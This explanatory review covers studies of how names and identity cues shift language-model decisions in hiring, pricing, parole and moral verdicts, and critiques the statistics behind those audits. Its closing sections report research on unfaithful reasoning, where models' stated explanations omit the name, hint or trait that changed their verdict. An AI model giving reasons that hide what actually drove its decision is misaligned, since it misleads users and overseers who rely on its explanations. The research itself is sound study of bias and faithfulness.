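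All six models are now old. Tonneau and colleagues later found that GPT-5.2 and two small open models usually gave similar average advice for Black and White names, although the name in their prompts belonged to the person asking.

### Why better evidence can displace the name

Julian Nyarko, one of the researchers, explains why the name effect shrinks in Stanford HAI's interview *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024). If the training text includes classified ads in which sellers with Black-sounding names ask less for their cars, the model relies on that association when the prompt gives no details about the car. A price-guide value gives it a much better basis for an answer.

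A weighted average describes this process:

estimate = w × (guess from the name) + (1 − w) × (guess from the evidence)

Let s be the typical error of a guess based on the name alone and e the typical error of a guess based on the evidence. If the errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average of the two guesses gives the first a weight of w = e²/(s² + e²).

In this invented example, the seller's name alone suggests that a bicycle is worth $200 if the seller is White and $160 if the seller is Black, with a typical error of $100. All the other evidence points to $400, but some of it is more precise than the rest.

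| Evidence | Typical error | Weight of the name | White seller | Black seller | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | $200 | $160 | $40 |
| "Good condition" | $200 | 80% | $240 | $208 | $32 |
| Make, model and year | $50 | 20% | $360 | $352 | $8 |
| Price guide | $10 | 1% | $398.02 | $397.62 | $0.40 |

The calculation assumes that the evidence implies the same price under both names. Suppose the model estimates $400 from the make, model and year for a White seller but only $385 for a Black one, perhaps because it assumes a more worn bicycle. The gap in the third row is then 0.2 × $40 + 0.8 × $15 = $20 instead of $8. The house description probably had this kind of effect, since the value of a three-bedroom house depends on the neighborhood, which the model had to infer.

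Numbers may also remove the gap simply because they nearly determine the answer. In the chess prompt, the named player had a rating of 1800 and the opponent 1600. The standard formula for chess ratings gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76, and GPT-4's average answer was 0.76 for every group. When the prompt only described the player's skill, GPT-4 gave men an 85% chance of winning and women 79%. When a prompt about athletes said that similar players ranked between 40th and 50th, all of GPT-4's answers were identical. A new gap appeared when the prompt gave campaign funds, which can't be converted into a chance of winning in this way.

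This limits what the result implies for hiring. A résumé contains a lot of evidence, but no number that an employer can use to calculate whether to interview someone.

### Details about the employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added context about the employer instead of the candidate. They used up to 120 real information technology résumés, varied the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. The realistic prompts named a company, such as Meta, and quoted its careers page's description of its culture. Both the simple and the realistic prompts also included one of four instructions against discrimination.

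This table averages the results over the four instructions. A positive gap favors candidates with Black names.

| Model | Accepted, simple prompt | Accepted, Meta prompt | Gap, simple prompt | Gap, Meta prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | 1.9 points | 11.6 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 53% | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 68% | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 8.4 |
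| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The models also favored women, usually by a smaller margin. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of models that explained their decisions and found no mention of race or gender, even where changing the race or gender had reversed the decision.

The effect also appeared without names. When the researchers replaced names with membership of an alumni network, four open models favored graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers neutralized the patterns of internal activity that distinguish Black from White people in a separate set of prompts. This makes race a more likely explanation than prestige.

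Deleting the section that contained most of the diversity language in Meta's careers page text left gaps of similar size, which is some evidence that this language does not cause them. The evidence is limited because the remaining text still included principles such as "Give people a voice" and "Serve everyone". General Motors' text, which also produced gaps, has a paragraph headed "Be Inclusive". A company description with no such language would be a better test.

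### Separating the employer from the selection rate

The Meta text also made every model more selective, which can widen a gap by itself. Accepting 95% of candidates leaves little room for acceptance rates to differ, while a model that accepts about half has many more borderline résumés.

Log-odds give a rough estimate of how much the lower acceptance rate contributes to the increase. Claude Sonnet 4's gap of 1.1 points in the simple prompt corresponds to a difference of about 0.085 in log-odds. At the lower acceptance rate, the same difference would produce a gap of just under 2 points, far below the 8.9 that Karvonen and Marks measured. For Mistral, the same calculation gives about 4 of the 11.6 points measured. The gaps in the simple prompts are imprecise, but selectivity probably explains only part of the increase.

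Another comparison keeps the Meta text but changes the selection rate. When the models had to give brief reasons before deciding, they accepted 80% to 87% of candidates, with racial gaps of 0 to 4 points. The researchers then added an instruction to accept only about the top 10%.

| Model | Accepted before | Accepted after | Log-odds gap before | Log-odds gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 20% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
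| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 62% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 47% | 0.01 | 0.29 |

GPT-4o's log-odds gap hardly changed, so the stricter cutoff can account for almost all of the difference in its results. Gemini's gap rose from near zero, which the cutoff alone can't explain, so the instruction may have changed how Gemini compared candidates as well as how many it accepted.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Salinas and colleagues mostly added facts about what the model had to estimate, while Karvonen and Marks kept the résumé the same and changed the job and the hiring standard. A page about company culture may even make the name more useful as a clue, because the model then has to judge a candidate's fit, and a résumé contains little information about that. This is only a possible explanation, and it doesn't account for the direction of the gap.

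The housing charity could separate these influences by testing eight versions of its prompt. The versions would cover every combination of three choices: whether the rental file is brief or detailed, whether the prompt describes the landlord's values, and whether it limits viewings to one applicant in ten. For each version, the charity would report the approval rate and the gap in both percentage points and log-odds.

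### More evidence about the candidate

A fuller profile doesn't always shrink group gaps. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations. They stated race, gender and disability instead of using names. Models trained to follow instructions selected Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones, and women 13% more often than men.

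These models gave Black and female candidates more credit than White and male candidates for the same skills and work experience, and a larger penalty when the profile omitted work experience. More evidence could therefore widen a gap in favor of Black candidates, as can happen in the weighted average when the same evidence means different things for different groups. Names may not have the same effect, since explicit labels are a much stronger cue.

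*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested how four recent open models scored AI-written résumés for 14 jobs in India. The study removed required qualifications from some résumés and compared surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames. It found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

Removing qualifications from a résumé opened large score gaps between some names. With the complete résumé for an IT job, GPT-OSS-120B gave both Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy 85 out of 100. After Roy and colleagues removed two qualifications, Nadar, whose surname was in the disadvantaged group, scored 55 and Duraisamy scored 78. This fits the idea that names matter more when evidence is weak. But the researchers picked out such cases after seeing the results, and in other cases the gap went in the opposite direction. Unless reruns under the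 same name give stable scores, the differences could be random.

Two other studies suggest that Karvonen and Marks's results aren't limited to their prompts. Arcuschin and colleagues tested Karvonen and Marks's résumé dataset with other prompts and also found that several models favored Black names. Claude Sonnet 4's gaps were 3.0 and 3.7 points in two versions of the test, well below its 8.9-point gap with the Meta text. Differences in the prompts and acceptance rates could explain the smaller gaps. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favored women when the prompts were in Japanese and included a Japanese company and Japanese-style résumés. Instructions to be fair did not remove the preference.

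### Real requests to a chatbot

In the largest study of real prompts, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI found very small name effects in most everyday use. They replayed the opening messages of ChatGPT conversations with different stored user names. They tested six of the company's models with names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and grouped about a third of the prompts into 66 common tasks.

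Another language model compared the responses. If Mary was advised to become a nurse and John a doctor, that model could count the pair as a harmful stereotype. Random variation can also produce the reverse pair, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones.

They found no significant differences in accuracy or other measures of quality. The rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on a random sample of English prompts. The rates were highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded 2%. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task. This resembles the shrinkage in the price estimates, because a request to fix code largely determines the answer, while a request for a story leaves the model much more freedom.

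The results for race are less certain because the model's ratings of harmful stereotypes matched human ratings closely for gender but less well for race. One racial difference appeared in restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

Further training can reduce one kind of group difference and increase another. Eloundou and colleagues found that gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that people or other models prefer. Wang and colleagues found that the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large in instruction-trained models as in the matching models without that training. The instruction-trained models also gave qualifications three to five times as much weight, so part of the change may come from responding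 more strongly to everything in the profile.

Eloundou and colleagues kept the user's message the same under every name, so their method can't detect differences that arise because people from different groups ask about different things or write in different ways.

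## What repeated hiring studies agree and disagree on

Researchers have audited hiring more often than any other task, so it offers the best test of whether name effects replicate. Four studies each tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and found four different patterns. In the first, White names scored higher under one of three prompts. In the second, women and minorities scored higher. The third found an advantage for women but a penalty for Black men, and the fourth found an advantage for White people and for men.

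### Three early audits

In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 give scores from 1 to 100 to ten résumés, each for a different occupation. They used 32 names, four for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and avoided names that suggest a particular social class or a recent immigrant. Each name appeared on each résumé 50 times under three prompts, which asked for an overall rating, the likelihood of an interview and the likelihood of hiring.

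In the overall ratings, White names scored 1.14 points higher than Asian names, 0.91 higher than Black names and 0.75 higher than Hispanic names. The other two prompts produced no significant racial gap. Armstrong and colleagues treated names as a random effect, but they made nine racial comparisons, three under each prompt, and only the one between Black and White names (p = 0.004) passes a Bonferroni correction. The researchers also tried résumés headed "anonymous" or "anonymized" as controls, then dropped them because the two labels got quite different scores. That difference serves as an unplanned placebo test and suggests that the model reacted to wording unrelated to race.

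The same model showed clearer stereotypes when it wrote résumés from a name alone. Of 80 résumés for Asian names, 15 listed work and education in Asia, while no résumé for a White or Black name listed work or education outside the United States.

Gaebler and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and an interview transcript. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, with 20 full names per combination. They changed pronouns and titles to match and assigned a college at random. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, rated the applicants from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women above men and minority applicants above White ones.

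Gaebler and colleagues replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, because the original district's racial diversity might have led the models to favor minority teachers. GPT-3.5 still favored women and minorities. The pattern also persisted with four reworded prompts, with résumés alone, and with an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidance.

The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the gaps come from training meant to correct bias. In its supplement, which covers eleven models, Gaebler and colleagues report that adding a random effect for names left the estimates largely unchanged. The rating differences corresponded to hiring-rate gaps of a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the strictest cutoffs.

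An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, built about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs by randomly combining work histories, education and skills from real ones. Each résumé got one randomly chosen name, so the study relies on a large sample instead of comparing the same résumé under different names. GPT-3.5 scored the résumés from 0 to 100. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, White women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower.

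These differences are small, but GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a gap of 0.303 points could mean that about 6 in 100 Black men scored five points lower. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black women would pass 1.7 percentage points more often than White men, White women 1.4 points more often, and Black men 1.4 points less often.

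Averaging over gender almost hides the effect of race. Black women scored 0.156 points above White women, which offset about half of the penalty for Black men, so Black applicants overall scored only 0.074 points below White applicants. Two audits of the same model could therefore report different racial gaps if they used different shares of men and women.

An and colleagues adjusted their standard errors by job, not by name. They also repeated the analysis on 500 random subsamples, but these drew on the same names. If there were ten names per group, and the names' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of a gap between two groups would be at least 0.22 points. The penalty for Black men would then no longer be statistically significant.

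The 2025 version added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, bringing the total to five models. All five favored women, but the evidence about Black men is less clear. The abstract by An and colleagues attributes the bias to "many models", while the researchers' VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), first refers to most models and later to all five.

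### Fourteen models under one design

Gao and colleagues gave every model the same test, which makes their results easier to compare. They took 6,006 real job postings from large US companies and created four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was typically Black or White. The model was given the company, job title, location and posting date, and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone screen.

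In this table, positive gaps favor White applicants or men, and negative gaps favor Black applicants or women. The flip rates are for race and were calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Racial gap, in points | 95% interval | Flip rate | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 1.82 to 2.43 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −0.73 to 0.02 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
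| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 | −0.40 to 0.07 | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 | 8.1% | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | −0.61 to 0.27 | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
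| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 | 6.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | −0.48 to 0.21 | 7.4% | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model to significantly favor White applicants or men. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favored Black applicants, and seven of those results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender significantly favored women, although Gemma's result was not significant after the correction.

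Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias reversed between model generations, but their older generation consists of one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They date it to May 2023 and give no version number, though OpenAI has offered several versions. Armstrong and colleagues used version 1106, and Gaebler and colleagues used version 0125, which favored women and minorities. A second model from 2023 with the same pro-White gap would make the case for a generational change much stronger.

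The paper also reports that racial and gender gaps are correlated across models, and suggests a common cause in training. The correlation in the table is about 0.3, but it falls to −0.07 when GPT-3.5 is excluded. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gap in favor of women and no significant racial gap, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favor of Black applicants and only a modest gender gap.

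The intervals don't account for variation between names, and the paper doesn't state how many names it used. If there were 40 per racial group, GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.61 points would not be statistically significant if approval rates for names within a group had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The larger gaps for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B are much harder to attribute to the choice of names, because the standard deviation would have to be about 4.8 points for GPT-3.5 and 6.8 for Llama.

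Each model answered each request once, at temperature 0 and with a single prompt. Without reruns, nobody can tell how many of the flips came from the name. Temperature 0 also makes the size of a gap depend on how selective the model is. GPT-3.5 approved 91% of applicants and Llama 3.1 8B approved 42%. GPT-3.5's racial gap is smaller than Llama's in percentage points but larger in log-odds (about 0.26 versus 0.12).

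Unreadable answers probably made little difference. Gao and colleagues excluded them, but every racial gap in the table matches the difference in flips divided by all 24,024 pairs. The figures would not match if a model had lost many pairs.

GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and the same kinds of profiles. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Each comparison may still be fair within its own test, but something besides the names seems to have changed between the two tests.

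### Where the results agree

The table compares the three early audits and the one by Gao and colleagues with the preregistered audit by Vohra and Ravikiran.

| Study | Direction | Size | Names | Correction for many tests | Placebo or baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | White names favored under one of three prompts | 0.8 to 1.1 points out of 100 | 32 | None reported | Two nameless labels, later dropped |
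| Gaebler and colleagues | Women and minorities favored | A few percentage points in hiring rates | 160 | None reported | Reruns in a pilot |
| An and colleagues | Women favored, Black men penalized by many models | 1 to 3 percentage points in hiring rates | No number in the main text | None reported | None |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 favored White people and men, later models mostly the reverse | Up to 3.0 percentage points for race and 5.8 for gender | Not stated | Bonferroni | None |
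| Vohra and Ravikiran | No significant difference | Hiring gap of 0.2 percentage points against Black names | 40 | Benjamini-Hochberg | Rankings with names from one group, planted disparities |

The most consistent finding is that models from 2024 and 2025 favor women. The pattern appears with real applications, artificial résumés and short profiles, and in ratings, yes-or-no decisions and direct choices between two candidates. All 22 models that Rozado tested on direct choices chose women more often.

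Some models have favored women under several study designs. Claude 3 Haiku did so in the audits by Gaebler et al. and Gao et al., and again in *Fragile preferences*, a study of how the order of candidates affects a model's choice. In that study, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time, which agrees with its result in the table of fourteen models.

*JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. This is weaker support, because a model counted if it was biased in just one industry. The preference may be fading. Two later models in the table of fourteen showed no gender gap, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in five models from 2026.

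Studies agree less about race. Recent chat models rarely favor White applicants in yes-or-no decisions, but some studies find that they favor Black applicants and others find that they favor neither group. Wilson and Caliskan found a preference for White names in embedding models, but it reversed with a different name list. Bloomberg's rankings with GPT-3.5 favored different groups for different jobs.

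*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) also reports less racial and gender bias in recent models. But it finds that bias related to educational background, which an audit limited to names would miss, remains significant.

A null result is reassuring only if the model can distinguish suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. *Fairness Is Not Enough* tested résumé-screening tools on résumés that didn't match the job, and several tools that had seemed relatively unbiased failed to detect the mismatch. Armstrong and colleagues ran a similar check before their audit and found that GPT-3.5 scored a teacher's résumé lower for a software job than for a teaching job.

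### Different models or different designs?

If models get the same names, prompts and cases, differences between their results come from the models or how providers run them, so the contrast between GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B in the table of fourteen can't be due to the name list alone. But the models differ in age, size and training at once. Llama 3.1 8B favored Black applicants by 3 points and Llama 3.3 70B by almost nothing, which could reflect the larger model's size or its later training.

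Researchers have to keep the model fixed and change one part of the test to isolate the effect of design. Karvonen and Marks did this by adding a company description, which widened the gaps in favor of Black candidates. Rozado did it by having the model rate candidates separately instead of side by side, which nearly removed the advantage for women. *The Silicon Ceiling* provides weaker evidence because Armstrong and colleagues did not test whether the racial gaps differed between their three prompts. The gap was significant for one prompt but not for the other two.

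Nobody can say which difference between the four GPT-3.5 studies explains their disagreement. They used different names, jobs, questions and temperature settings, and at least two used different versions of the model. Vohra and Ravikiran make the same point about the wider literature, where studies differ in models, materials, cues and measures at once. Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by running all four designs on one fixed version of the model, then swapping one element at a time, starting with the name lists.

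The same uncertainty applies to newer models. Qwen3.5-397B favored Black applicants by about 1 point in the table of fourteen. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit also included it, along with four other models. The combined interval for all five excludes an advantage above 0.2 points for Black names in yes-or-no hiring decisions. But that audit used only 12 hiring profiles, and the other four models could have offset an advantage in Qwen's results.

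### When the audited model changes

Even a well-designed audit describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. Facchini audited four models as startup investors in September 2025 and tried to repeat the test a year later. By then the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service used in the audit, so only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same identifier.

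Facchini sent GPT-4.1 the same prompts and compared nine effects of the founder's gender, origin and university. Tested jointly, the effects had changed significantly (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant after correction when the analysis clustered answers by name. Facchini bootstrapped the individual effects but not the joint test, so with only 36 names the joint p-value may be too small.

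The preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations over the year, then stayed at 0.38 in another test five weeks later. In Claude Fable 5.1, the same preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88 within five weeks, and the change remained significant after correction. But short-term instability can look like a lasting change. Within a single test, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference rose from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second.

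A replacement model can also keep a bias but express it differently. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders. Among funded founders, it gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more. In its successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to about €9,000. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would conclude that the bias had shrunk.

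Employers may not learn about such changes in time. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, but Facchini found that providers promise at most six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases where the promised notice could be checked against the actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months and gave three. Google kept the name Gemini 3.7 Flash available but redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in its changelog but not in the model's responses.

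An employer can keep the audit's prompts and rerun them whenever the provider announces a change. Providers can also change how they run a model without announcing it, so the employer should repeat a smaller set of them at regular intervals and record the date and exact model version each time.

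## Name effects on moral and policy verdicts, and whether stated reasons hide them

People also ask models what someone should do, such as whether a judge should grant parole or a hospital should approve an organ transplant. Researchers have varied names and other identity cues in such questions. If the name changes the verdict but the model's stated reasons never mention the name, some researchers call the reasons unfaithful, meaning that they misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

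### Seventy decisions

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as parole, work visas and adoption. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. One version of the questions explicitly stated every combination of nine ages, five races and three genders, which made 9,450 prompts. The other stated the age but signaled race and gender through a name and pronouns. Yang and colleagues later reanalyzed the scenarios from this study, the original DiscrimEval, with a paraphrase baseline.

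The researchers read the probability of "yes" directly from Claude 2.0 and compared each group with a white 60-year-old man. With explicit labels, the model favored women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups, and disfavored people over 60. With names, the racial effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black names was not statistically significant.

The choice of names partly explains why the effect shrank when names replaced explicit race labels. Human raters assigned the intended race to all the White and Asian names but to only 57.8% of the Black ones, which included Jada Williams and Naomi Green. If Claude recognized names as well as the raters did and responded only to race, Black names would have produced about 58% of the effect of the label. But the effect also shrank for Asian names, which the raters always recognized, so stating race explicitly probably had its own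 effect. The two versions may also have differed in other wording, because a language model rewrote each question to insert the name.

### Names, prestige and framing

For *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty wrote 3,000 short cases in ten areas, including sentencing, lending and healthcare. They compared three kinds of edit across eleven models.

| Edit | Example | Average flip rate |
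|---|---|---|
| Name or stated identity | James Smith becomes Jamal Washington | 2.2% |
| Prestige of a source | A top JP Morgan analyst becomes a retail investor's blog | 5.8% |
| Framing | "95% survived" becomes "5% died" | 5.0% |

The baseline was 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, and about 5% of these flipped. Identity edits flipped verdicts less often, at 2.2% of nearly 1,100 pairs and below 5% in all ten areas. A true rate of 5% would almost never produce a result that low in so many pairs, so the baseline probably doesn't suit these cases. For example, some synonyms may have changed a case's meaning. A better baseline would use same-group name swaps in the same cases.

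The averages for prestige and framing are also close to the baseline. Of the 30 combinations of area and edit, only three have 95% intervals entirely above 5%: prestige in finance (22.6%), framing in finance (20.4%) and prestige in hiring (10.9%). Prestige can also be relevant, since a bank's top analyst may know more than an anonymous blogger. The small effect of identity is the more secure result. With a flip rate of 2.2%, the average gap between the two versions can't be larger than 2.2 points.

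The study applies a Benjamini-Hochberg correction to 330 tests, one for each model and combination, but does not report how many passed. Each model saw only ten cases per combination, so a test would need five flips to pass on its own.

The paper also describes a check that compares the real edit with random word substitutions. To pass, the real edit must "win" in more than 55% of cases. It can win only where it flips the verdict, so its win rate can't exceed its flip rate. With flip rates this low, even a real effect would fail the check.

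Basu and Chakraborty also built 200 identity pairs from real criminal records. GPT-5.2's verdict flipped in 7.5% of them, compared with 2.0% of the invented cases. Real cases may be harder to decide, but the interval around the 7.5% rate, 4.6% to 12.0%, includes the 5% baseline.

### Dilemmas and simulated juries

Newer studies of moral judgment often use cues other than names. *Moral Safety in LLMs* gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas and either stated each person's race and gender or had the model work them out from a logic puzzle. With the puzzle, decisions against the person rose by 4.4 points, while those in the person's favor rose by only 0.9. The shift remained when the analysis included only correctly solved puzzles.

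The paper concludes that models behave fairly mainly when a label makes the prompt look like a fairness test. But the average shift went against every group, including men and White people, so the puzzle itself may have changed the answers. A puzzle about an irrelevant trait, such as favorite colors, would test this. The shift was most consistent for women, with 11 of 13 models moving against them (p = 0.022), but that result wouldn't pass a Bonferroni correction for the eight groups tested.

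*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) put 550 sentences into 27 versions with different genders and pronouns, and found that judgments of fairness changed in all six model families tested. Some of these edits also change the grammatical person, so they may alter the apparent speaker as well as the gender. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, collected 432,000 verdicts from simulated jurors. The defendants differed in background and the jurors in ideology, which strongly affected how severe the verdicts were. Lukk's aid requests did vary names, but the resulting differences were small.

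### The argument from silence

The argument that a model's reasons are unfaithful has three steps:

1. Changing the name changed the verdict.
2. The model's explanation doesn't mention the name.
3. The explanation therefore leaves out a cause of the verdict.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this kind of argument influential with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They took ambiguous questions about two people from a test of social stereotypes and added weak evidence about what each person was doing. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) explain in *Walk the Talk?* that a model could then cite this evidence to defend a stereotyped choice. Turpin and colleagues found explanations that masked bias in this way.

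*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) describes an automated test that uses the same reasoning and inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

The second step depends on what researchers count as a mention. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two methods of checking whether models acknowledged a hint in the prompt gave rates of 69.7% and 82.6% for the same responses. A response can also mention a trait without citing it as a reason for the decision. In tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' likely race but sometimes dismissed it as irrelevant to a loan.

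The first step is a bigger problem, because a verdict can change without any help from the name.

### A parole example

Suppose a model advises on parole and gives reasons that never mention the prisoner's name. For one file, it answers "yes" in 55% of runs under the name Greg Baker and 50% under Jamal Washington. (The example is invented.) In 1,000 pairs of independent runs, the expected results are:

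| Greg | Jamal | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 275 |
| yes | no | 275 |
| no | yes | 225 |
| no | no | 225 |

The verdict flips in 500 pairs, but this doesn't establish 500 unfaithful explanations, because running Jamal's file twice without changes would also flip the verdict half the time. The evidence that the name matters is the surplus of 50 flips in Greg's favor, and a researcher can't tell from an individual pair whether it belongs to that surplus.

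Someone could reply that the name raises the chance of "yes" every time Greg's file is run, so every explanation omits an influence. That is different from claiming that the name decided the verdict. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, require a faithful explanation to include all the critical causes, but not every internal computation. An influence worth 50 points would clearly be critical, but it is debatable whether one worth 5 points is.

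Three controls would help, each in a different way.

Running each file repeatedly shows which verdicts the name affects. An average gap of 5 points across many files could mean 5 points in every file, or 50 points in a tenth of them and none in the rest. In the second case, stated reasons that don't mention the name leave out an actual influence in only a tenth of the files. Twenty runs per name would usually reveal a 50-point gap in a single file, but finding a 5-point gap would take about 1,570 runs per name.

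Matched seeds remove many of the random flips. If the verdict is the first word of the answer and both names get the same random draw, only about 50 of the 1,000 pairs flip, all in Greg's favor. Because the draw is the same, the change of name caused those flips. As in the audit of pain care, matched seeds help less when the model reasons before answering. But when the verdict comes first, the written reasons can't have produced it.

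Placebo names show whether a model's stated reasons hide a racial preference. If the placebo name Todd Walsh also gets "yes" in 50% of runs, the stated reasons hide only an advantage for the name Greg Baker.

### When the evidence is stronger

Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the younger candidate, now a man, in only 30. The drop of 44 points is about seven standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to chance. The model's explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

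The prompt stated the candidates' genders, so the example doesn't show how a name would affect the choice. But at least 44 of the 74 choices of the younger woman, or about 60%, depended on gender. In the parole example, the corresponding minimum is 50 of 550 approvals, or 9%.

A model's explanation can also omit a detail that made the model more cautious. In another question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping at a bake sale, and the model had to say who was incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered that they couldn't tell, and gave the ambiguity of the question as the reason. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, both models often picked the man who had asked for help. The references to wealth had apparently made the models more careful, but their explanations didn't mention this effect.

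*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether inconsistent answers could account for misleading explanations, using scenarios that included moral dilemmas. Most of the unfaithfulness it measured remained when the model's behavior was consistent. Random variation in answers is therefore not a general explanation for unfaithfulness, but each study still has to rule it out.

In tests with planted hints, models also often omit the hint from their stated reasons. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an answer inserted into the prompt only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A planted answer influences a model much more strongly than most names do and pushes it toward one particular choice, so its effect is easier to identify.

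### Counting omissions across many cases

Arcuschin and colleagues look for a pattern across flipped verdicts instead of relying on single flips. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if significantly more verdicts flip in one direction than in the other and the model cites the factor in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. For example, in a test with 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often and cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases.

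That percentage probably understates how often the model mentioned religion when it mattered. The reported p-value implies roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favor of minority religions and 130 against. If the 130 were random, about 130 of the 220 probably were too, which leaves about 90 attributable to religion. The model cited religion in about 43 flipped cases. If all 43 were among those 90, it cited religion in nearly half of them, well above the 30% limit. Even under this generous assumption, it left religion out of about half of the 90 explanations. The data therefore support the claim that Claude's reasons sometimes omitted religion when it mattered, but they don't show which explanations did so.

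A stated reason can also be part of the cause of a verdict. In one pair of loan applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive under one religion but as outweighed by good credit under the other. Religion may have changed how the model judged the debt, and that judgment may have decided the loan. To test this, an auditor could insert the reasoning written for one applicant into the other's file and ask for a verdict. If the verdict matches the inserted reasoning, the stated reasons affect the decision but leave out the influence of religion. If it matches the applicant's religion instead, the reasons probably just justify a decision the model would have made anyway.

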